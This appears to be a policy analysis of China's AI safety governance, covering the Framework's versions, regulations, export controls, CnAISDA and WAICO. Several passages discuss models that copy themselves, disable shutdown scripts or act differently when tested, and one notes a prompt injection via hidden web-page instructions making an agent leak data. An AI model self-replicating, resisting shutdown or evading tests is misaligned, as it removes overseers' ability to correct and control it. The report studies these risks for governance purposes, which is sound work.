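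Under version 1.0, a model that copies itself in a developer's laboratory is easy to recognise as uncontrollable AI, because the description of that risk includes self-replication. But neither of the two countermeasures it gives for ethical risks fits this case. The first is to filter data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, which is unrelated to self-replication. The second is to equip AI systems in key sectors, such as government, critical infrastructure and health, with efficient emergency controls. A model still in the laboratory is not yet working in any of these sectors.

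The responsibilities listed in the Framework have a similar gap. The Framework says developers should test their models in an isolated environment, write a detailed report and suggest improvements, but it does not ask them to send the report to anyone. It asks only service providers to report incidents to the "competent authorities", and only for systems already in operation. Developers should also create reliable alignment algorithms, meaning methods that keep a model's behaviour in line with human values. Users in key sectors should keep AI under human authorisation and control, and be able to switch quickly to people or older methods after an accident.

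Two of the governance measures could fill part of this gap. Under one, systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity would be registered and protected throughout their life, including during development. Under the other, developers and providers would share information about risks through a common mechanism, with emergency plans and drills. But the AI Safety Governance Framework sets no threshold for registration and names no agency to run either scheme. Until those details are settled, the developer in this example could follow all the guidelines for developers and continue training without telling anyone.

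Version 2.0 gives the developer more relevant guidance. It says that people should make the final decision at critical stages, and that a circuit breaker or one-click control should be ready for extreme situations. But the sentence saying that a control system "should be established" doesn't specify who should establish it. It is also unclear whether one attempt at self-copying counts as an extreme situation, and whether the company or a regulator would decide. The grading system may not settle this either, because regulators are meant to adapt it to each sector, and an unreleased general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one sector.

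Version 3.0 lists the model's behaviour among the inherent model risks, so it concerns the developer directly. Under the framework, developers, service providers and users should each have clear safety responsibilities. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CNR, government departments improve the rules and standards and strengthen monitoring, while companies have the main responsibility and should build safety into every step from design to retirement. The report adds that companies need internal procedures to detect, trace and deal with problems.

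Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, told CNR that assessment would have three layers: companies test themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. In this example, the developer would have found the problem in the first layer and would then have to decide how serious it was, possibly before anyone outside the company knew about it. Neither the principle on loss of control nor the division of work CNR described sets a point at which the developer must stop training or names a regulator it must inform.

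The cases in version 3.0 also raise doubts about the remedy in version 2.0. If a model can disable a shutdown script, a circuit breaker will work only where the model cannot reach it. Engineers could, for example, put the breaker on separate hardware or deny the model permission to change the software that stops it. And if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the developer might never see the attempt at copying.

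### Who drafted it

TC260 is the only author named in version 1.0, which has no page of credits. Version 2.0, which TC260 released with CNCERT under the CAC's guidance, lists more contributors. According to Sheehan and Singer, they include the most influential technical organisations close to the government, as well as leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Lin (2025) gives a similar account in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, published in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describing the government as the drafter and the other organisations as its partners.

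TC260 again worked under the CAC's guidance on version 3.0. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the organisations involved, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre. It refers to other research institutes and companies only in general terms and does not mention Zhou Bowen's working group.

These credits suggest that the Framework is not just one committee's opinion. Developers who help write the list of risks may take it more seriously, though they have a reason to keep the countermeasures light. It is unclear from the organisations named which individuals wrote the passages on loss of control, or whether any of them had signed an IDAIS statement.

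### How seriously to take it

Sheehan and Singer see version 2.0 as evidence that concern about AI has widened in China's policy community. They point to its fuller treatment of open models, weapons and loss of control, and to how it pairs risks with countermeasures. They conclude that Beijing may be giving "real weight" to talk of safety that had been mostly symbolic. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, went further in an explainer for Chinese readers. Hong considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes, and wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy.

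The change in 2025 looks somewhat smaller when compared with version 1.0. In 2024 the drafters had already described both AI-assisted weapons and AI that seizes control, and one of their main measures against weapons stayed the same. In 2025 they mostly added emphasis and some ways to respond, such as the circuit breaker. Version 3.0 is better evidence for Sheehan and Singer's view, although it came out eleven months after their article. In that version, the drafters reported behaviour in real models and drew conclusions from it about whether safety tests could be trusted.

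The Framework would reveal less about Chinese thinking if it were aimed mainly at foreigners, but Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is domestic. TC260 launched version 2.0 at China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and Chinese standards bodies had already begun to turn version 1.0 into standards. Some evidence does suggest a foreign audience. The drafters say they wrote version 1.0 to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and TC260 publishes every version in English as well as Chinese. When version 2.0 came out, a CNCERT official said it would help advance international cooperation, according to China Daily.

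The same argument mostly holds for version 3.0, which TC260 launched at the 2026 cybersecurity week in Jinan. But version 3.0 has a stronger diplomatic element than version 1.0. In 2024, version 1.0 supported a new international institution within the UN framework, whereas version 3.0 names WAICO, which China had proposed, as a platform for cooperation. SESEC had described version 1.0 as a neutral "toolbox" that other countries could adapt, and also expected new Chinese standards to follow it. The Framework can serve both purposes because a list of technical risks is as useful to foreign regulators as to Chinese ones.

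A more serious doubt is whether the countermeasures are adequate. Sheehan and Singer raise this doubt about open models, and it applies to other parts of the Framework too. As the example of the self-copying model shows, version 1.0's measures against loss of control barely cover the laboratory, where the danger would probably first appear. It is reasonable for the first version of a general framework to identify problems and leave the engineering to later standards, but the Framework's value then depends on what the standards bodies do next.

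Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped draft version 3.0, told CNR that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails. Wang also wanted stronger technical tools and compliance requirements for risks that cut across fields such as data security and personal information. These comments are an unusually direct admission that testers are not yet ready for some of the work the drafters have in mind.

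It is also hard to tell how much priority the drafters give to extreme risks, because they list them alongside many others (nearly thirty risks in version 2.0). Sheehan and Singer expect binding regulation to remain mainly concerned with controlling political content. Concordia AI reports that CAICT acknowledged the danger of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. This does not directly contradict version 3.0, since an official could reasonably want engineers to fix models that disable shutdown scripts in tests now, while regarding a model that people can no longer stop at all as a remote risk.

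The 2026 text uses "loss of control" in a way that makes it easy to blur that distinction. The leading example in its fifth principle is an agent whose behaviour gets out of hand, which could describe an assistant that deletes the wrong files or a system that takes over other computers. Work on the ordinary failures of agents may help with the extreme ones, since both require limits on permissions and a reliable way to intervene. But a regulator could also make office assistants much safer and count that as progress on loss of control without ever testing a frontier model for self-replication.

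Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told China Daily (*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026) that version 3.0 of the Framework was not mandatory, but that regulators might use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. Wen also thought that companies could win users' trust by following it, and that the strength of safety measures should depend on the risks that appear as the technology develops, with no fixed balance between safety and innovation. Version 3.0 similarly proposes regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out new products under supervision and with some room for mistakes.

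## Which of these ideas have become binding rules?

No Chinese developer appears to have a legal duty to test a model for catastrophic risk before releasing it. Developers must register public chatbots, set up committees to review the ethics of their AI projects, and tell the government before they transfer certain AI technology abroad. But none of these duties requires a developer to find out whether its model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its operators' control.

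| Instrument | Date | Force | Bearing on weapons misuse and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing of generative AI services | Since August 2023 | Binding on public services | General warning, no set test |
| TC260's AI emergency response guide | 22 September 2025 | Voluntary | Brief mention of AI-driven cyberattacks |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law | Passed 28 October 2025, in force January 2026 | Law, but directed at the state | Risk monitoring and oversight in general |
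| AI ethics review measures | 2 April 2026 | Binding on universities, institutes and companies | Review before a project starts, no set test |
| Rules on AI companions | Issued 10 April 2026, in force 15 July | Binding | None |
| TC260's report on agents | Spring 2026 | Voluntary | Limits on autonomy, ways for people to intervene |
| Registration of AI exports | 16 October 2026 | Binding at once | No safety test |
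| Export control list | 16 October 2026 | Draft | Would ban the export of some AI hacking technology |

### What the filing system tests

To get a public chatbot approved, a company must test it against TC260's technical document of February 2024. The document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the chatbot's answers to a sample of them must pass.

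The same document gives providers only a general instruction on frontier risks, with no test questions or pass mark. It tells them to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for people using AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

Adding a few questions about weapons would not turn the filing into a test for catastrophic risk. A 90 per cent pass mark may be reasonable for rude or politically awkward answers, but a model that gave a terrorist useful help one time in ten would be very dangerous. A question bank also tests only what a model says. Testers have to give a model tools and watch what it does to find out whether it would copy itself or disable a shutdown script.

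According to Concordia AI, CAICT acknowledged in November 2025 that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values.

The filing requirement also leaves out some of the most important cases. A group of Chinese legal and industry experts, including staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained in *Science* in 2025 that Chinese rules concentrate on companies that provide AI services and exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. A developer can therefore publish a model's weights without filing the model, but it would have to file a public chatbot built on them. The group thought the exemptions had helped innovation. It still wanted "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the extreme risks of misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety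 in China #23*.

The filing system is probably still the quickest route to a real testing requirement. Regulators already see models before launch and can reject them, so they could add frontier tests without building a new system. Those tests would cover only public services unless regulators also removed the exemptions.

### The Cybersecurity Law and the emergency guide

Although the revised Cybersecurity Law carries large fines, its new article on AI contains nothing a developer could violate. Under Article 20, which is in the chapter on support and promotion, the state is to support research, improve ethical guidelines, strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight, and encourage the use of AI in cybersecurity. Concordia AI reads the article as a policy signal that creates no new obligations.

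The CAC would need a legal basis to make developers evaluate frontier models, and it could later cite Article 20. A company could object that the state's promise to improve its oversight does not authorise new burdens on anyone else. Nobody is known to have tested the point.

TC260's emergency response guide came out a week after version 2.0 of the Framework. It divides AI incidents into three kinds:

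- content incidents, in which a system produces harmful or illegal material, including hacking techniques
- data incidents, such as leaks and poisoned training data
- cyberattacks, such as tampering with a model or overloading a service

The guide grades incidents on four levels, according to the importance of the service or data affected, the business losses and the harm to society. Its examples of the top level include AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Under the guide, companies should form response teams, hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and suspend or retrain a model when necessary. They should also report significant incidents to regulators.

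In the earlier example, an unreleased model tries to copy itself to another server. It has not produced illegal content, and no outsider has attacked it. The developer could perhaps classify the copied weights as a data leak, but the reason for alarm is that the model tried to copy itself. The guide is also written for service providers, and the model is not yet part of a service. Concordia AI found no reference in the guide to loss of control, or to any dangerous misuse other than cyberattacks.

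Xi had called for AI emergency response systems five months earlier, and the guide provides some of the groundwork. A company that has practised shutting down a service and knows which official to call will probably be better prepared for a worse emergency. The scientists' proposal in Venice went further by including a national authority for catastrophic risks and warning signs agreed in advance.

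### Companions, ethics committees and agents

The CAC and four other agencies issued binding rules on AI companions in April 2026. The rules cover services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exclude tutoring bots and office assistants. Companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to minors, and need a parent's consent for users under 14. If a user seems to be at risk of suicide, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The December 2025 draft would have required a person to take over the conversation, but regulators replaced this with a softer duty. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) explains that industry would have struggled to meet the draft requirement at scale.

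These rules don't cover weapons or loss of control, but they show how fast China can turn a listed risk into a legal duty. TC260 warned about emotional dependence on humanlike systems in version 2.0 of the Framework, and binding rules followed seven months later. Version 1.0, from September 2024, described AI that copies itself and seizes control, but more than two years later no comparable rule exists. This may be partly because companion apps already have users, many of them young, while a model that takes control is still a forecast. Companion apps are also close to the online content that the CAC has regulated for years.

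The ethics review measures received less attention but may matter more for frontier AI. The industry ministry and nine other bodies now require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they go ahead. The draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the ministries removed that exception. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An institution may hire an outside service centre to review a project, but the same centre may not carry out both reviews.

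A developer therefore has to consider a project's ethics before building the model, even if it never offers the model to the public. The 2023 generative AI measures do not require this. An ethics committee could ask whether a planned model might become able to deceive its testers, and could block the project. But reviewing a plan does not test the finished model, and a committee inside a company may find it hard to stop the company's most valuable project. CAICT and a national standards institute are planning standards on ethics risk assessment and on the skills reviewers need. How well reviews address catastrophic risk will depend largely on whether those standards mention it.

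The authorities have responded quickly to AI agents, but mostly with advice. In early 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China. The industry ministry warned of security risks through its vulnerability database on 5 February, and in March CNCERT described how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which got more than a million views on one social network. Concordia AI reports that TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, configuring and removing OpenClaw safely.

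TC260 followed this with a 90-page report on agents in general. The report describes 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Most of the threats are everyday ones, such as data leaks, tools used without permission, and failures that spread from one system to another. But TC260 also recommends limiting how far agents may act on their own and building in ways for people to intervene. A standard on these two points could help prevent loss of control even if it were written for office software. Developers could ignore it unless a regulator made it a condition of approval.

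### Export controls

The export rules of October 2026 are the only binding measure here that officials have justified by the need to keep advanced AI under human control. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they plan to ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) took comments on the list until 15 November, and no final version is known. But exporters of the listed technologies have had to register since the day of the announcement.

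The draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. It would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. It would restrict exports of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities, and might restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026), though the draft doesn't name any models.

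A commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that non-state actors could use such technology to endanger national security and the common security of humanity. The IDAIS scientists had made much the same argument in London in April. The spokesperson also said China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and of losing control of it.

Safety is unlikely to be the only motive. The same draft covers solar cells and gene therapies, which China has commercial and strategic reasons to protect, and the ministry points out in its full statement that other major economies have export controls too. The ministry had been considering the idea for months, and in the summer it reportedly discussed controls on both open and closed models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), according to a July brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think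 tank (FDD, 2026).

In 2023 and 2024 the scientists asked governments to register models above a threshold of capability or computing power. At first sight, they got part of what they asked for. The draft has such a threshold, and companies are already registering. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) quotes a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October.

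The difference is that a company has to register only when it transfers a technology abroad, licenses it for use there or passes into foreign control. It reports the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. It doesn't have to report a model's dangerous capabilities or show that anyone has checked for them. A company that built a model of 5 trillion parameters and used it only inside China would have nothing to register. Size is also a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model trained for hacking could do more harm than a larger general one.

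The exceptions are also generous. Foreigners can go on using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, because no technology leaves China. The ministry plans to exempt technology that is already public and to give automatic licences to developers who open-source their models. Concordia AI wrote in the headline of its analysis that this was "not the end of open weight". The London signatories had considered delay most important for open-weight models. Beijing may tighten these exceptions later. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* suggests that it may introduce graded rules to balance the risks of open models against their benefits.

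The commerce ministry could act quickly because the Foreign Trade Law already allowed it to control technology exports. No statute gives an agency equally clear authority to order safety tests within China.

### The missing AI law

A general AI law could provide that legal basis, and several groups of Chinese scholars have drafted one. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), who leads one of the groups, has made the boldest proposal on frontier AI. In a late 2025 essay, Zhou argued that the State Council should be able to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou cited leading AI scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. But this power was not the essay's main subject, and Zhou saw it as a step to take after China had passed a comprehensive law.

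In spring 2026, the CASS group published plans for its next draft that include something close to the missing duty. Developers of foundation models would have to monitor and assess risks, and take technical measures to prevent catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or by failures that spread. The same requirements would apply to agents. At about the same time, a group centred on the China University of Political Science and Law published a research agenda calling for safety standards for frontier technology, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. This agenda is further from a legal text than the CASS group's plans.

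Scholars at Nanjing University took a different approach in April 2026, with a draft of only 13 pages that leaves the details to later regulations. It prohibits certain uses, such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Its high-risk category is based mostly on where AI is used, such as in courts, schools or hospitals, but also covers systems whose capabilities could trigger systemic risk. An unreleased frontier model might fall under that provision, but unlike the CASS group, the scholars do not single out loss of control.

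Experts' drafts of a unified AI law were in the news again in October 2026, but none binds the government, and some Chinese commentators oppose having such a law. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were "not ripe" for one and that a systematic law would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. Zhang Linghan, the lead author of another expert draft, has defended a gradual approach. *AI Safety in China #21* reports that Zhang wants legislators to add AI provisions to laws they are already revising, such as the one on road traffic. This would suit self-driving cars better than general-purpose models, which don't belong to any one field.

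The government has recently sounded more eager to legislate. The NDRC, the planning commission, promised in July 2026 to speed up work on an AI law, according to the technology site IT之家, and repeated the promise on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, the official who spoke in November, also announced safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI. If "life cycle" includes training, such standards could apply to models that the filing system does not cover. But Wang did not say whether the standards would be mandatory or include tests for dangerous capabilities.

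Much of the announcement was meant to reassure companies. Wang promised transition periods, help with compliance, and regulatory sandboxes for different industries. The commission will encourage developers to disclose risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities. In *National Business Daily*'s account of the press conference (2026), Wang discussed job losses, discrimination, deepfakes, privacy and emotional dependence, but not weapons or loss of control.

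The country's new five-year plan also calls for "trigger-based" regulation (触发式监管), according to Phoenix's *中国给AI装上"安全阀"* (2026). The term resembles the scientists' warning thresholds, but it is unclear what would trigger regulators' involvement. It could be a model's capabilities or an accident that has already happened. Wang's plans cover the period to 2030.

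## How did China get its own AI safety institute, and what does it do?

Even if Chinese regulators had the legal power to demand tests for catastrophic risk, someone would have to design and run them. Britain and the United States created AI safety institutes (AISIs) in November 2023, partly to do this. China followed fifteen months later with CnAISDA, a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. CnAISDA represents China in discussions with foreign institutes, but it does not test models and has no known staff or budget of its own.

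### From Bletchley to Paris

The British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit. The British institute planned to test, for example, whether language models made it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. According to Singer and colleagues, whose history of CnAISDA draws on dozens of interviews, a small group of well-connected Chinese experts increasingly wanted an institute of their own.

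The idea of a Chinese AISI surfaced publicly in June 2024 at BAAI's annual conference, where several Chinese members of an AI safety panel expressed enthusiasm for it in response to Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A month later, the Third Plenum called for oversight systems for AI safety, and many observers expected an institute that would test frontier models. A senior official in Jiangsu province wrote about the plenum's goal in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models safe and controllable.

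Meanwhile, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of other governments pledged to build an international network of AISIs. China attended the summit but did not join the pledge. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Some Chinese experts took part in the meetings as individuals.

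Nobody has explained China's absence. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) gives three theories that observers discussed in private. Chinese agencies may have been slow to agree on an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited.

Several groups in China were by then competing for the role. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and a group in Shanghai launched its own institute in July. At the United Nations in September, Zeng showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to an AISI. A website with the same Chinese name appeared around the same time, but it listed no people or organisations. In early November, AI policy experts in Beijing still said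 the official institute had not been announced.

Zeng also launched the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) in September 2024. It works as a kind of AISI for Beijing, a city with the rank of a province. Neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai group was a founding member of CnAISDA. However, Zeng is one of CnAISDA's listed experts, and his employer, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a founding member.

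Beijing-AISI has continued its own research. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues credit Zeng's group with a set of tests called ForesightSafety Bench and with work on autonomous AI agents, robots, and catastrophic and even existential risks. The city institute's daily work therefore seems closer to that of a foreign AISI than the national association's does.

CnAISDA's website went online shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris, and the summit's official programme called the association "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". Xue Lan, who chaired the launch on 11 February 2025, said CnAISDA would represent China in dealings with AISIs around the world.

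The launch event was only partly about safety. Its theme was progress in AI technology and its uses, according to the organisers' report, the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). An official from an industry ministry laboratory talked about AI in farming, business and health care. The most direct warnings about extreme risks came from two foreign guests, Tegmark and Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada. Cass-Beggs argued that preventing loss of control depended mainly on the few countries with frontier technology, and that a global network of safety institutes should be the foundation for their cooperation.

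By then, some of the governments that China wanted to meet were losing interest in AI safety. France and India had announced their own institutes in January without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. CnAISDA's founders chose a looser structure than the first AISIs had, but they kept those institutes' concern with catastrophic risk.

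### Eight founders and two names

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* sorts the founding members into three groups:

- universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation
- state-backed laboratories: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- government think tanks: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

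Tsinghua is at the centre of the network. CnAISDA uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number, and Andrew Yao leads both a Tsinghua institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. When CnAISDA's website opened, it listed ten experts but gave no roles for them, and nobody had announced a director. Fu Ying became the association's main public voice, though the site did not list her.

CCID is the unexpected member because it had little previous connection with AI safety. It belongs to the industry ministry and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID might provide administrative support or represent industry among the many safety specialists.

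A coalition also spared the government from choosing between Beijing and Shanghai, or between the ministries and the universities. Canada, France and India had likewise spread the work across existing organisations. The disadvantage is that each member keeps its own staff, funders and priorities, so CnAISDA can speak for its members but probably cannot tell them what to do.

The association's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 (literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts development first. The Chinese name appeared on Zeng's slide in 2024. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. However, the organisers' English report on the launch has "Development and Safety" in the headline and "Safety and Development" at the end, so the word order there looks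 more careless than strategic.

The founders also chose "association" over "network", perhaps to avoid confusion with the international network of AI safety institutes. Fu Ying used "network" in her newspaper article that week.

### Who stands behind it?

CnAISDA's founders said from the beginning that they had the government's support, but for five months no official confirmed this in public. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who runs an innovation centre at the NDRC, said several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI identifies this as the first such confirmation.

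Huo did not say which part of the government had given its support. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had suggested the NDRC as a possible sponsor. One of its officials has since vouched for the association, which makes that a little more likely. The industry ministry is another candidate, since it oversees both CAICT and CCID. If the NDRC is the sponsor, CnAISDA's advice may go first to economic planners, who have no system for checking models comparable to the CAC's approval of public chatbots.

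### Compared with the British institute

The UK institute is a government body that started with a budget of £50 million a year (about $68 million) and has had more than 100 full-time staff. Its researchers test models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities and study how developers could write safety cases, which the IDAIS scientists asked for in Venice. Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, and concluded that it was not set up to do much independent research, testing or policy work.

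Some of CnAISDA's members, including CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models. Paul Triolo, an analyst who attended WAIC in 2026, thinks the Shanghai laboratory may be the most technically capable evaluator of frontier models in China. The laboratory trains large models itself, so its engineers can study a model's internal workings and training as well as its answers. It also runs OpenCompass, a platform that compares models on hundreds of benchmarks. For its 2025 tests of frontier risks, the laboratory used Inspect, a program the British institute had developed.

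But the laboratory has a conflict of interest, because it develops models that compete with the ones it might judge. Triolo also found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model.

China thus has both the expertise and the power to test models before release, but in separate institutions. The Shanghai laboratory knows how to test for deception and self-replication but has no known right to see a company's unreleased model. Regulators see public chatbots before launch but mainly check whether the content is acceptable. CnAISDA could combine this expertise and power, because its members include both the laboratory and CAICT, which works for the industry ministry, but nobody has given it that task so far.

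Triolo thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese AISI. In this view, Beijing is building a network in which the Shanghai laboratory makes the testing tools, while Tsinghua and Beijing-AISI work out which risks deserve attention. China has governed semiconductors and quantum technology through similar networks. Triolo's argument is a fair correction to the idea that nobody in China does an AISI's work, but Triolo agrees that China still lacks a trusted, independent evaluator of frontier models.

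### The six-point initiative

At the Paris launch, CnAISDA presented an initiative on international cooperation with six proposals:

1. a global framework centred on the United Nations, in which AISIs discuss common risks and exchange good practice
2. joint efforts against disinformation and against terrorists, extremists and organised criminals who use AI
3. agreement on the most serious risks and more investment in safety research
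4. more sharing of information about standards, regulation and research between scientists, companies and governments
5. joint research on safety technology, with expert panels to identify and assess global risks
6. help for developing countries, including platforms for safety testing

The third proposal, the closest to the scientists' statements, is for scientists and governments to agree on risks and red lines and to set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Yao, Xue and Zeng had signed a very similar request in Venice five months earlier. The Venice statement also called for a safety case for any model that passed a threshold, while CnAISDA's founders did not say what should happen to such a model.

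The Chinese version is weaker still. It keeps the consensus on red lines and the reference to existential risk, but it has no thresholds and provides only for "early warning" (预警) about systems that might pose such risks. Without a threshold set in advance, there is no agreed point at which everyone can see that a model has gone too far, and whoever issues the warning can decide later how serious the danger is. The difference may come from a hurried translation, but a Chinese official who read only the Chinese text would not have seen a request for thresholds.

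In the first proposal, CnAISDA's founders also wanted the international community to stay informed about the most advanced systems and to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese text refers to curbing the "distribution" (分发) of such models, which for an open-weight model would presumably mean preventing its release. Yet Fu Ying defended open-source models in the same week, and the founders did not explain how the two positions fit together.

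All six proposals concern cooperation between countries and institutions, and none would require a Chinese developer to test a model, report a result or delay a release. The initiative is non-binding, and unlike the Framework, it does not come from a state standards committee.

### A public plenary, then a closed meeting

CnAISDA's first major public event after Paris was a three-hour session at WAIC in July 2025. The conference had never before devoted a main session to safety. Yao, Xue, Hinton and Bengio took part, and Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The industry's safety pledge was also reissued at the session in an expanded form.

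At CnAISDA's panels in Shanghai, foreign and Chinese experts discussed ways to verify safety agreements and the risks of many AI agents acting at once. Elmgren and colleagues thought many in the audience were probably hearing about these ideas for the first time. CnAISDA's role here was only that of a conference organiser, though this is useful work for an association without a budget.

Singer and colleagues had proposed WAIC 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. They wanted to see how seriously senior leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The results were mixed. Huo confirmed the government's backing, and companies renewed their promises. But Premier Li Qiang said much the same about safety as he had the year before, and Chinese developers faced no new legal duties.

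CnAISDA was less visible at WAIC in 2026. Its known event there was a closed-door meeting on the evening of 18 July about frontier AI and critical infrastructure, attended by just over 70 people. They included conference delegates from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

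Yao opened the meeting by naming three risks from frontier AI: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think. He also presented Tsinghua's latest work on automated testing. Xu Wei of Tsinghua spoke about safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a model for rating how well an organisation manages AI safety. All of this research came from CnAISDA's members. The founders listed were the same eight institutions as in Paris.

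The change need not mean that CnAISDA has declined, since a small private meeting may be better than a public plenary for discussing how to test dangerous models. The guest list suggests that foreign officials and researchers still find CnAISDA useful. It continues to describe itself as "representing China", but now shares that role with a much larger organisation.

### WAICO

Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same conference where CnAISDA held its plenary. State media said its aims were to deepen cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*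 (2026) reports that Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South.

Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and create working groups. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists three priorities for WAICO: building AI skills and access in developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the United Nations.

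WAICO's membership has grown quickly. Seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). SESEC lists 37 members, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, Britain, Japan or any European Union country. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). China was the first founding member to ratify it, out of 38 by then, and WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

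The IDAIS scientists had asked for an international body to coordinate safety standards and check whether states complied with them. WAICO is supposed to promote safe and trustworthy AI, and its Council could set up a working group on frontier risks. But none of its three priorities involves checking compliance, and most of its members have no frontier developers to check. Cass-Beggs's argument in Paris applies here too, because a body without the United States cannot do much to prevent loss of control of American models, however many other countries join.

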